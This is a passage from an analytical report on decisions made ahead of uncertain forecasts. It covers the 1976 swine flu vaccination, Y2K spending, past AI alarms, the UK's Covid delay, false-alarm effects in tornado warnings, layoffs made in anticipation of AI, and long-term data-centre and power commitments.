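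Despite these harms, the officials may still have been right to act in March. Even if they had known that vaccinating 40 million people would kill 20, at a 2% chance of a pandemic the programme would have saved lives on average if it prevented more than 1,000 deaths in a pandemic. That was quite possible, since the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 each killed tens of thousands of Americans. By December, though, ten months had passed without an outbreak. If the chance had fallen to one in 10,000, the programme would have had to prevent 200,000 deaths in a pandemic just to offset the 20 it caused, and neither of those earlier pandemics killed that many Americans.

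The officials' worst mistake, according to Neustadt and Fineberg, was to treat making the vaccine and giving it as one decision. Sencer's memo presented the whole programme as "go or no go" within two weeks, but only the manufacturing was that urgent. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) explains that flu vaccine was grown in fertilised hens' eggs, and the industry was about to slaughter the roosters it kept for the purpose. The government could have made and stored the vaccine, then decided later whether to use it. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make officials stop and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

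CDC staff had a serious argument against storing the vaccine. It took two weeks to produce immunity, and in that time flu could spread through a city and reach others by air travel. The programme also needed ten weeks to vaccinate about a fifth of the population, so the lead time, in the sense used earlier, was probably longer than the warning time. Sencer and Millar, who had both helped to run the programme, add that in 1918 an outbreak at an army camp in April came months before the widespread outbreaks of late summer, so a quiet spring was little evidence that the danger had passed. They maintain that when people could die, it is better to err by doing too much than by doing too little.

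That argument supports vaccinating before the winter, but it gives no basis for deciding when to stop. By August the world had gone six months without a case of swine flu. Ford still had no basis for changing course, because the advisers kept saying that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown. As Fineberg told the Bulletin of the World Health Organization, "possible" can mean one chance in ten or one in a million.

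The World Health Organization recommended a "wait and see" policy in the same year. Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, finds that limits on what its member states could do, including whether they could vaccinate everyone, drove that decision. The policy is therefore poor evidence of better judgement.

Neustadt and Fineberg recommend that officials decide before they start what evidence, on which points, would make them change course, and what they would change to. They also want officials to write down every assumption. The 1976 plan assumed one dose per person, for example, but trials showed that children needed two. A board preparing for AI could likewise name the evidence that would end a programme as well as the trigger that would start it.

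The programme left some benefits, including a better system for detecting side effects, but it damaged the reputations of the people who ran it. Sencer lost the directorship in February 1977. A year later the health department asked Congress for $15 million to vaccinate people at high risk from flu, a far more modest plan. Some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed at a proposal "from the same folks who brought us swine flu".

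### The year 2000 bug

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Programmers knew exactly when this would happen and how to correct it, but not how much would break if they left it alone.

Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999) reported an early estimate of the cost by John Koskinen, who led the American government's Y2K preparations. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) collected several other estimates.

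| Source of the estimate | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| John Koskinen | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research company | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| Gartner Group, consultants | $150–225 billion | Not given |
| A journalist at Newsweek | Not given | $500 billion |

After all this spending, almost nothing serious happened. Some American Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies charged customers twice, and a spy satellite system worked badly for a while.

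The economist John Quiggin had doubted the danger of Y2K before 2000 arrived. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) argues that most of the money spent on it was wasted, and the best evidence comes from countries that spent little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only its critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw all but essential embassy staff from some of the unprepared countries. Those countries had few problems, and so did small businesses and schools that had ignored the warnings.

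Quiggin also thinks the evidence was good enough by the middle of 1999. Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would occur that year, which implies about twice as many in 2000. No critical system failed in 1999, so the same ratio implied no critical failures in 2000. Quiggin would have repaired the few systems that had to run without interruption and fixed the rest if they failed.

Defenders of the spending reply that successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed. A payroll system repaired in 1998 looked the same on 1 January 2000 as one that had never been faulty. This also weakens Quiggin's point about 1999, because many organisations had finished their most important repairs by then.

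The Senate committee judged the spending necessary and gave several reasons why late starters did well. Late starters could use diagnostic tools and experience from the countries that had started early. Multinational companies repaired their own foreign offices and pushed local suppliers to prepare. Many organisations turned their computers' clocks back, while others kept extra staff on duty or switched to manual work. The committee also thought that organisations had kept quiet about problems because they gained nothing by reporting them. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described some.

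The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that developing countries depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. That may explain Vietnam's experience but is less convincing for Italy, where computers were widely used. Quiggin also asks why Australia didn't copy the late starters if waiting for other people's tools worked well. Australia could have, but not every country could, because someone had to build the tools first.

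IDC estimated that exaggerating the Y2K danger had cost $70 billion worldwide, Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald. That is about 22% of IDC's figure for total spending, far less than the "most" that Quiggin claims was wasted. The head of New Zealand's Y2K commission rejected the estimate as flawed logic, because IDC had drawn its comparison from countries such as Russia and Bulgaria. Nobody has settled the matter, and according to Slate, no government, company or university later investigated whether the money was well spent.

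The strongest evidence of waste concerns the chips inside lifts, vehicles and factory equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of them would fail. Tests in the last three months of 1999 found a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Organisations could have tested samples much earlier, before replacing equipment because of the projection. A trial like the insurer's would have saved them many times its cost.

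Few managers argued for spending less, which Quiggin attributes to the risk of blame. A manager who saved money by waiting would have received little credit if nothing broke, and might have been sued if something did. A manager who spent too much could say that the repairs had worked. This pressure was strongest in English-speaking countries, where people sue more readily, and those countries also spent most heavily.

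Part of the money bought something useful. The Senate committee found that many organisations made their first accurate list of their computer systems, and that some of the spending only brought forward purchases they would have made later. Both lower the true cost of the false alarm, but neither justifies replacing a lift controller that worked.

### Two earlier alarms about AI

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. The forecast that Japan would then dominate the world's computer industry alarmed other countries. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck made this case to American readers in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*.

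The United States responded within months. Its defence research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. The goals included a self-driving vehicle and an AI assistant for fighter pilots. Britain set up the Alvey Programme, which cost about £350 million over five years, of which the government paid £200 million.

Japan's project ended in 1992 after costing the government roughly $400 million. Its researchers built working parallel computers, which divide a problem among many processors, but found few customers for them. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that specialised reasoning machines had little advantage. The American programme also fell far short of machine intelligence, though it helped advance parallel computing. Alvey trained researchers and got universities working with companies, but it didn't make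 Britain a leading computer manufacturer.

Both governments responded to Japan's plan as though it had already succeeded. They could have watched for evidence that the Japanese machines did something useful, and by the late 1980s there was little. Still, funding research is one of the less wasteful responses to a false alarm, because the people it trains can work on something else. Self-driving vehicles arrived about three decades after DARPA began funding one, and a firm that had built its business on the original schedule would have gone bankrupt long before then.

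The second alarm came from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI. At a 2016 conference in Toronto, he said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that American radiology programmes had offered a record 1,208 training places that year, 4% more than the year before. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, and vacancy rates were at record levels. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed over 400 radiologists, 55% more than when Hinton spoke, although it also used hundreds of AI models. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of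 images.

That qualification explains most of the error. AI did become very good at finding particular abnormalities in scans, so the technical part of the forecast held up much better than the advice. But radiologists also choose which scans to order, discuss the results with other doctors and take legal responsibility for the diagnosis. When reading a scan became quicker, hospitals could do more scans.

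Almost nobody followed the advice, so the harm from it is mostly hypothetical. At the 2025 rate, closing the training programmes for five years would have meant about 6,000 fewer new radiologists in a country that was already short of them. Reopening the programmes would not have helped quickly, since a radiologist needs about five years of training after medical school. Continuing to train radiologists would have done much less harm, even if AI had replaced them in 2021. Some young doctors would have had to retrain in another speciality, which is hard on them but takes only a few years.

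### The lost weeks of early 2020

The UK's response to Covid-19 is an example of a missed warning. By the end of January 2020, China had locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, and Britain had found its first cases. In its November 2025 report on political decisions, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry called February 2020 "a lost month" and summed up the response of the four UK governments as "too little, too late".

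The British government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The inquiry cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. It found that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the government had introduced milder measures sooner.

A week mattered so much because infections were doubling every three or four days. Waiting seven days for better evidence meant making the decision with about four times as many people infected. Acting a week earlier would have cut deaths by less than three-quarters, partly because people had already begun to stay at home. In the option models in the previous section, delay reduced returns modestly. Here each week of delay multiplied the damage, so even quite good evidence could not have justified waiting.

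The figure of 23,000 comes from a model, and nobody can test it because Britain did not lock down on 16 March. Some critics also think the inquiry gives too little weight to the harm lockdowns did to schooling, health and the economy. The criticism of the government's response in February is harder to dismiss, because it could have used that month to expand testing and prepare hospitals without closing anything. These preparations were small, had long lead times, and would have been useful even if the outbreak had been mild.

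The government had a pandemic plan, but it was for influenza. In an earlier report, the inquiry concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. An organisation can therefore take a warning seriously for years and still be unprepared, if it plans in too much detail for one version of the event.

### Why the cases don't add up to a rule

The death tolls from the 1976 vaccine and the 2020 delay can't be used together to set a threshold for acting on pandemic warnings, because one comes from a vaccination and the other from a late lockdown. The vaccine killed perhaps 20 to 30 people, and a week's delay in 2020 may have killed 23,000, about 1,000 times as many. With those figures, the cost-loss rule would have a government act on any pandemic warning with a probability above 0.1%. A government that locked down the country at every one-in-a-thousand warning would do enormous damage.

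These episodes are also a biased sample, because people remember them for ending badly or absurdly. Including the telecoms overbuilding of the 1990s would make acting early look worse, and including floods that well-kept sea walls held back would make it look better. There is no complete list of forecasts that organisations acted on or ignored, so nobody knows what proportion were false alarms.

Even a complete list of false alarms and missed warnings could mislead. In the Bulletin of the World Health Organization, Fineberg observes that when a disaster is unlikely, the person who calls the preparations excessive will usually turn out to be right. Similarly, someone who predicts that a homeowner won't need insurance this year will be right in most years, but advising the homeowner to go without it would still be bad advice.

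The hazards also differ in how well people understood them. The computer bug had a known date and a known repair. Flu experts had a vaccine and three well-recorded pandemics to learn from, but some still read too much into a few cases. They counted 1946, 1957 and 1968 and concluded that pandemics came every 11 years, but the pattern did not hold. Forecasters of superhuman AI have no earlier arrivals to study and no tested remedy. The forecast about radiologists is the closest match because it concerned AI and jobs, but it was one man's remark about one profession and a much weaker technology.

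### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

A false alarm may do further harm if people stop listening to warnings. Senators' mockery of the flu proposal in 1978 suggests that this happens, but one anecdote can't show how often. Tornado warnings provide far better evidence, because American forecasters issue thousands of them and about three in four are false alarms.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used this record in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They calculated the share of recent warnings in each area that had been false, then compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, adjusting statistically for other differences such as the strength of the tornado. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, a tornado killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more.

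This effect was about as large as the effect of how early warnings came. Issuing more warnings would catch more tornadoes but also raise more false alarms, and Simmons and Sutter concluded that casualties would not fall overall if forecasters issued either more warnings or fewer. The study measured who was hurt but not whether people had ignored a warning, so some other difference between the areas could explain part of the result.

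In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto compared official records of tornado warnings with four surveys of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates were unrelated to the actual share of false alarms in their county. That share also didn't predict whether they took shelter. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they protected themselves.

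The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. People may tell a survey that they take shelter when they don't, which would make Simmons and Sutter's casualty figures the better guide. But residents who don't know how often their local warnings prove false can hardly be reacting to the exact rate. False alarms probably weaken later responses somewhat, but much less than the story of the boy who cried wolf implies.

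An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), suggests how forecasters can limit the harm. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer that was sometimes wrong. They made worse decisions when the rate of false alarms was very high or very low. Reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference, but when the forecast included the probability of freezing, participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

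Boards hear warnings about AI much less often than Oklahomans hear tornado warnings, and they may wait ten years to learn whether one was right. In the meantime, they will probably judge forecasters by their short-term predictions. If an adviser says that AI will replace the claims department by 2029 and it doesn't, the board will stop listening. An adviser who gives that outcome a 25% chance, and proposes a preparation that is worth its cost at those odds, can return in 2030 with a new estimate.

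## What happened when firms cut staff in anticipation of AI?

Many firms have already changed their staffing because of what they expect AI to do. In *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential—Not Its Performance*, Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) surveyed 1,006 senior executives from 32 industries and 11 countries. They asked about staff cuts made because AI was already doing the work, and about cuts and hiring freezes made in anticipation of AI. *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, from the newsletter Work Forward, quotes the answers.

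| Staffing decision | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Large cuts in anticipation of AI | 21% |
| Low to moderate cuts in anticipation of AI | 39% |
| Less hiring in anticipation of AI | 29% |
| Large cuts because of AI already in use | 2% |

The headline ratio in the Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026) comes from dividing 60% by 2%, but the 60% includes small cuts and the 2% counts only large ones. Comparing only large cuts gives a ratio of about ten to one, which is still large.

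Davenport and Srinivasan founded the institute, which advises companies on AI, and its partner Scaled Agile sells AI training. Both businesses benefit if executives conclude that firms are handling AI badly and need help.

### How many jobs are involved

Economists working with central banks have found much smaller effects. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. According to Charter, a publication about work, 5% of the executives thought AI had reduced their headcount, mostly by less than 5%, and 4% thought AI had increased it. In 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that most firms were retraining staff instead of replacing them (Campus Technology, *AI Adoption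 Leads to Retraining, not Replacing, Workers*, 2025).

Part of the gap between the surveys may arise because an executive who froze hiring in the hope of better AI could truthfully answer that AI itself had changed nothing. The samples also differ. The 60% figure probably doesn't apply to the economy as a whole, but the contrast between anticipated and actual use may still hold for the firms in the survey.

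Other surveys report shares in between. Chief Executive's *C-Suite Survey Finds AI Already Cutting Jobs At One-Third Of Companies* has the highest of these, although 53% of the chief executives in its January index planned to employ more people in 2026. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* is more useful because it compares expectations with results. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisations, but a year later only 14% reported that it had. Still, 39% now expect cuts over the next year. Managers overestimated how soon AI would let them employ fewer people, even though AI models mostly turned out to be more capable than forecasters had expected.

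Announced AI layoffs are also a small part of the labour market. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, or about 0.3% of the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

Companies are attributing a growing number of job cuts to AI. *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’* (Zillman, 2026) reports a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which found that companies cited AI for 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025. The count for the first four months of 2026 was already 49,135, according to *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026). These counts miss hiring freezes, which firms rarely announce, and include any layoffs that companies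 wrongly blamed on AI.

### Did the cuts pay?

Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives at companies with yearly revenue of at least $1 billion that were testing or using AI agents or other automation. About 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce. Companies with high returns from automation had done so at nearly the same rate as those with modest gains or losses.

If firms earned their returns mainly by employing fewer people, the successful ones should have cut more often. However, Gartner's conclusion that workforce reductions "do not create return" is stronger than its evidence supports. Gartner compared how many companies made cuts, so a company that dismissed 1% of its staff counts the same as one that dismissed 30%. Struggling companies may also cut the most, which would hide any benefit. The executives answered in the third quarter of 2025, when many cuts were too recent to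 have produced returns. Gartner also has a commercial interest, since it sells advice on AI and recommends that firms invest more in skills, roles and ways of working.

*90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes a study of American public companies over five years. Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues combined millions of employee reviews from the website Glassdoor with financial reports and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs. On average, share prices barely moved when companies announced layoffs because of AI. Employees' comments about AI became sharply more negative after such layoffs, and firms whose employees were more negative about AI tended to be less productive. Managers' optimism about AI in some 10,000 calls with investors was not significantly related to productivity.

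Ma concludes that layoffs are self-defeating, because frightened employees resist the technology that is supposed to make them more efficient. The drop in sentiment after layoffs is good evidence that they frighten employees. The claim that frightened employees resist the technology rests on a correlation, which bad management could also explain. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) reports that Glassdoor reviewers who criticised AI gave senior management 1.9 out of 5, while those who praised AI gave 4.0. A badly run firm may have both unhappy staff and low productivity, whether or not it dismisses anyone.

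Layoffs of any kind have costs that are easy to overlook. Glassdoor's *Layoffs Cast a Long Shadow* estimates that disengagement and extra resignations cost a firm 5.2% of its payroll in the first year after a layoff. A firm that cut its payroll by 10% would lose about half of its first-year savings this way, not counting severance.

Productivity gains large enough to make up for such costs were still rare at the start of 2026. The Atlanta Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of firms in a survey of 748 financial executives had invested in AI during 2025. John Graham, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains executives perceived were more hoped for than realised.

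### Klarna's partial reversal

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known example of a firm changing its mind. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the total. Klarna said this equalled the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers got an answer in less than two minutes, down from 11, and Klarna expected to earn an extra $40 million that year.

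Klarna also acted on what it expected AI to do next. In December 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that AI could already do all the jobs people do, and that the company had stopped hiring about a year earlier. Its workforce had fallen from around 4,500 to 3,500, mostly because it did not replace people who left.

Five months later, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that its service quality had suffered. The company began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person. The first trial had only two agents, working remotely, and Klarna planned to recruit students and people in rural areas.

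Klarna kept the assistant and continued to shrink, although people often cite this episode as proof that AI failed there. By November 2025 it estimated that the assistant did the work of 853 agents, and it employed about 2,900 people, down from 5,500 in 2022. It dropped only its attempt to do without human agents. This reversal cost little because the company had shrunk mainly by not hiring and could bring in a few people on flexible terms.

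In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in customer service, saying a new AI voice system had reduced the number of calls. The staff's union replied that calls were rising and team leaders were having to answer phones, and it took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed all the cuts, apologised, admitted it still needed the jobs, and offered the staff the chance to stay.

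Other firms realised their mistake only after they had cut staff. HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* reports a survey by the outplacement company Careerminds, in which nearly a third of employers had refilled between a quarter and a half of the jobs they cut, and another 35.6% had refilled more than half. Some had found that the AI tools needed more human judgement than they expected. It is hard to know how typical these employers are.

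### Why did managers cut before AI could do the work?

Managers may have cut staff because they believed the forecasts, because they wanted to cut jobs anyway and found AI a convenient reason, or because they hoped to impress investors. Researchers could test each explanation.

| Explanation | What should also be true | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Managers believed the forecast | Cuts fall on the tasks they expect AI to take over, even at profitable firms | Board papers from before the announcement with the jobs cut |
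| They wanted the cuts anyway | Similar firms that never mention AI cut about as many jobs | Firms with the same sales and past hiring |
| They were signalling to investors | Listed firms announce more AI layoffs than private ones, especially around results | Listed and private firms doing similar work |

*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told a random group of German tax advisory firms how much of their work machines could do. These firms became more open to AI and saw automation more as an opportunity than a threat, but their short-term hiring plans did not change. So believing in automation doesn't automatically lead managers to cut jobs. But these firms had struggled to recruit for years, and an American software company with too many staff might react differently.

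Expectations about AI could also have reduced hiring of recent graduates. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson found a 13% fall, later updated to 16%, in their jobs in occupations such as customer service and computing, and attributed it to AI. Two Google economists objected that half of the fall had happened by June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's launch. They thought it implausible that firms could have installed AI and reorganised their work so quickly. This is a good reason to doubt that AI was already doing the work, but it doesn't rule out anticipation, because managers can stop hiring quickly if they expect AI to do the work later. Higher interest rates could also explain the timing.

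Many managers admit that their companies use AI as a pretext for job cuts. In a December 2025 Resume.org survey of 1,000 American hiring managers, 59% said that their companies presented layoffs or hiring slowdowns as AI-driven because it "plays better with stakeholders" than admitting to financial trouble, HR Dive reported. According to People Matters, 17% said that their companies did so explicitly and 42% "to some extent". The 17% is the safer figure, since "to some extent" could mean that AI was one genuine reason among several. Only 9% said that AI had fully replaced any roles.

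Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also said that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, a practice known as "AI washing". Amazon fits this pattern less well. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that AI would shrink the corporate workforce. But after Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts that October, he attributed them to culture and too many layers of management. A company looking for a flattering excuse would probably have kept the AI explanation.

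*Signalling.* Chief executives feel pressure to show progress with AI. Half of the 604 surveyed by the consultancy BCG believed their jobs depended on getting AI right by 2026, according to Work Forward. By the end of 2025, nearly 15% of the sentences about productivity in companies' calls with investors mentioned AI, according to research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reported by CIO Dive. The researchers concluded that companies were mostly talking about gains they expected.

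If the layoffs were signals, investors often didn't reward them. Ma found that the market's response was negative or close to zero for more than half of such layoff announcements. Block, a payments company, did see its share price jump when it cut about 40% of its staff in February 2026. The signalling explanation could still be right, because managers can send a signal that doesn't work, particularly if they remember Block's result and overlook the others.

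Firms also cut staff to pay for AI, a motive that overlaps with all three others. *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Gartner research in which 54% of businesses with at least $250 million in yearly revenue planned to fund AI through cost-cutting and reductions in sales, general and administrative staff. Only 4% were funding it from savings that AI had already produced. Microsoft and Meta have also said that they needed to cut jobs to free up cash, according to Angelo. The forecast causes these layoffs even if AI does none of the dismissed employees' work, because the firm believes the forecast enough to buy AI and cuts payroll to pay for it.

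None of the published evidence clearly separates these motives, and one manager may have all of them. A board can still test its own plan by asking whether it would make the same cuts if it could never mention AI in public. If so, the forecast isn't the real reason, and the board should judge the cuts as ordinary cost-cutting.

### The case for cutting early

The studies above mostly describe AI systems from 2025 or earlier, and AI has since improved faster than most people expected. A firm that cut too early in 2025 may have suffered for a year and then found that newer systems could do much of the work. AI already does much of the work in some offices. Forrester's *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?* describes AI agents displacing finance staff at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which was eliminating 2,500 jobs, or 5% of its workforce.

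Starting late can also mean dismissing more people. Suppose 10% of the insurer's 500 claims handlers leave every year, and in three years AI will do enough of the work that the insurer needs only 365. If it stops replacing leavers now, it will have 450 handlers after one year, 405 after two and about 365 after three, without dismissing anyone. If it keeps replacing leavers for two years and stops only in the third, 50 people will leave that year and it will have to dismiss about 85 more.

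A series of small layoffs may also do more harm than one large one. Glassdoor found that a second layoff hurt current employees' reviews about twice as much as the first. A firm that is confident it will need a large cut has some reason to make it all at once. But a firm acting on an uncertain forecast doesn't know how large the cut should be, and if it guesses too low, it will need a second round.

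The attrition example is the more persuasive argument for acting early, but it supports hiring fewer people, not dismissing the handlers the insurer already has.

### Which staffing decisions can a firm undo?

This worked example shows the difference between dismissing a handler and leaving a vacancy open, with all costs in months of a handler's pay. Severance costs 3, and recruiting and training a new handler costs 6. A contractor who covers the job for a year costs 18, compared with 12 for an employee. The insurer will learn within a year whether AI can do the job. If it can, the insurer will dismiss whoever is still doing the job, and otherwise it will need an employee in the post.

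| Decision now | Cost if AI can do the job | Cost if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a current handler | 15 | 12 |
| Dismiss the handler | 3 | 27 |
| Replace a handler who has left | 21 | 18 |
| Leave the vacancy open | 0 | 24 |

Dismissing the handler saves 12 if AI can do the job within a year and wastes 15 if it can't, so dismissal is worthwhile only if the chance that AI can is above 15/27, or 56%. Leaving the vacancy open saves 21 or wastes 6, so the chance need only be above 6/27, or 22%. An insurer that puts the chance at 40% should leave vacancies open but dismiss nobody. A forecast of superhuman AI by 2030 is not enough to estimate the chance that AI will be able to do one particular job within a year.

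The figures for dismissal are also too favourable, because they are calculated as if a new handler, once trained, were as good as the old one. Experienced handlers may not want to come back, and the insurer can't easily regain the trust of the people who stayed.

Retraining is easier to undo. A handler who learns to check an AI system's decisions can go back to handling claims if the system works poorly, and the insurer loses only the cost of the course and some working time. But retraining saves the least money at first, and if AI can soon check its own decisions, the insurer will have paid for a skill it doesn't need.

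Slower hiring is harder to undo than the table suggests, because the table leaves out the eventual shortage of experienced handlers. A firm can start recruiting again whenever it likes, but new trainees take time to gain experience. If a trainee needs eight years to become a senior handler, an insurer that takes on no trainees from 2027 to 2029 will have no new senior handlers from 2035 to 2037. Doubling its intake in 2034 would be too late to prevent this.

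One insurer could solve the problem by hiring experienced handlers from its competitors, but if every insurer relies on this, there will be nobody to hire. Each firm saves money by letting others do the training, so the industry may train too few people even if every manager foresees the shortage.

Some employers of young programmers may already be creating such a gap by employing fewer of them. Employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, according to CIO Dive's report on Stanford's AI Index. Nobody has established how much of the decline is due to AI.

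Forecasters can change their minds much faster than firms can recruit and train a new generation of staff. In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. A year later, Angelo reported that Amodei had retreated from that claim and suggested that AI could make workers more productive, although he still warned that its speed might bring major disruption. A firm that cancelled its graduate intake after the first statement could resume recruiting after the second, but it would be a year behind in training graduates.

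## Who bears the risk when data centres and power plants are built on a forecast?

Data centres and power lines take years to build and much longer to pay for, whereas a firm that stops hiring too soon can start again within a year. A wrong forecast of AI demand could therefore go on costing money into the 2040s, and some of that money could come from people who never chose to bet on AI.

### What the technology companies have promised to pay

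Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to plans Fortune listed in October. They have promised far more for later years. By the end of October, these four companies and Oracle had signed $1.3 trillion of leases that had not yet begun and $1.9 trillion of other orders, according to a Bloomberg count reported in Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026). Some leases run for 30 years, and part of the total is unrelated to data centres. Alphabet has promised the most, $1.08 trillion, with some payments due after 2031, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026).

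Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026) put the future leases at just over $700 billion in March, so they nearly doubled in seven months. The spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they now spend more than their operations bring in.

AI revenue is much smaller. Benjamin Todd puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion a year as of July. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* cites an estimate by the consultants Bain & Company that the build-out will need about $2 trillion of AI revenue a year by 2030. To reach that from $100 billion, revenue would have to almost double every year. The two companies' revenue grew much faster than that in the first half of 2026, but growth usually slows as sales get larger. Other firms also sell AI, and Google and Meta use some of the machines for their own search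 and advertising, so the gap is smaller than these figures imply. But Bain made its estimate before most of this year's commitments.

### Which promises could they escape?

A July column for Advisor Perspectives (2026) calls it wishful thinking that the companies could simply cut back if chatbots and coding tools disappointed. They have had to sign long, expensive contracts to get memory chips, buildings and power.

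| Commitment | Way out | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Building work under way | Stop or slow it | Half-finished sites earn nothing |
| Orders for chips, memory and network equipment | Renegotiate the order or resell the goods | Chips lose value within a few years |
| Leases on data centres | Find another tenant | If AI demand falls, other tenants will be leaving too |
| Power lines and power plants | Serve other customers | Other customers may be far away or need much less |

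Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) finds that risk is most concentrated at Oracle. Oracle has promised $260 billion for leases that mostly run for 15 to 19 years, and has warned that they may not match its contracts with customers. Suppose a company rents a data centre for 15 years at $1 billion a year and has a customer who pays $1.3 billion a year for the first five. It makes $1.5 billion in those years. If the customer then leaves and the next one pays less than $850 million a year, the company's losses over the last ten years will exceed that profit.

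So far, other companies have taken up unwanted capacity. When Oracle pulled back from expanding a campus in Abilene, Texas, Microsoft and Meta began talks to take capacity there, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft and Meta Add Nearly $50 Billion Each in Future Data-Center Leases*. But that happened in early 2026, when almost everyone wanted more computing power, so it is poor evidence of what a lease would be worth if demand fell.

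The companies could also try to renegotiate. But suppliers and data centre developers borrow against the companies' promises, according to a Morgan Stanley analysis reported in Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). If a technology company got out of a lease, the developer and its lenders would take the loss.

Economists normally expect doubt about returns to restrain investment. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, includes an optional setting for this kind of uncertainty. But the model assumes a single planner who invests for everyone and so takes account of every gain and loss. A developer who can pass part of a loss to lenders or other electricity customers has less reason to hold back.

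### How a forecast reaches other people's electricity bills

Electricity companies have to start building long before they know how much power data centres will use. In November 2025, AEP Ohio (2025), the state's largest utility, wrote to developers who had asked for a total of 13 gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The utility told them it could serve none of them before about the end of 2031, when it expected a new high-voltage line to be ready, and that some would have to wait until at least 2033.

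Connection requests are a poor guide to what developers will build. A developer doesn't know which utility can connect a site soonest, so it may submit requests for the same project in several places and build it in only one. If every developer does this in four places, 40 GW of requests represents 10 GW of data centres.

Utilities can't ignore requests until customers sign contracts. Where the grid is crowded, a customer can't sign until engineers have studied which new lines it needs, but the planners who approve lines want to see signed demand first. AEP, the parent company of AEP Ohio, calls this a "circular reference" and deals with it by counting some customers who haven't signed. In September 2025, AEP gave PJM, which runs the grid in Ohio and all or part of 12 other states, a figure of 11.1 GW for new data centres (AEP, 2025). This was 85% of the demand AEP was then studying, and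 none of those developers had yet signed.

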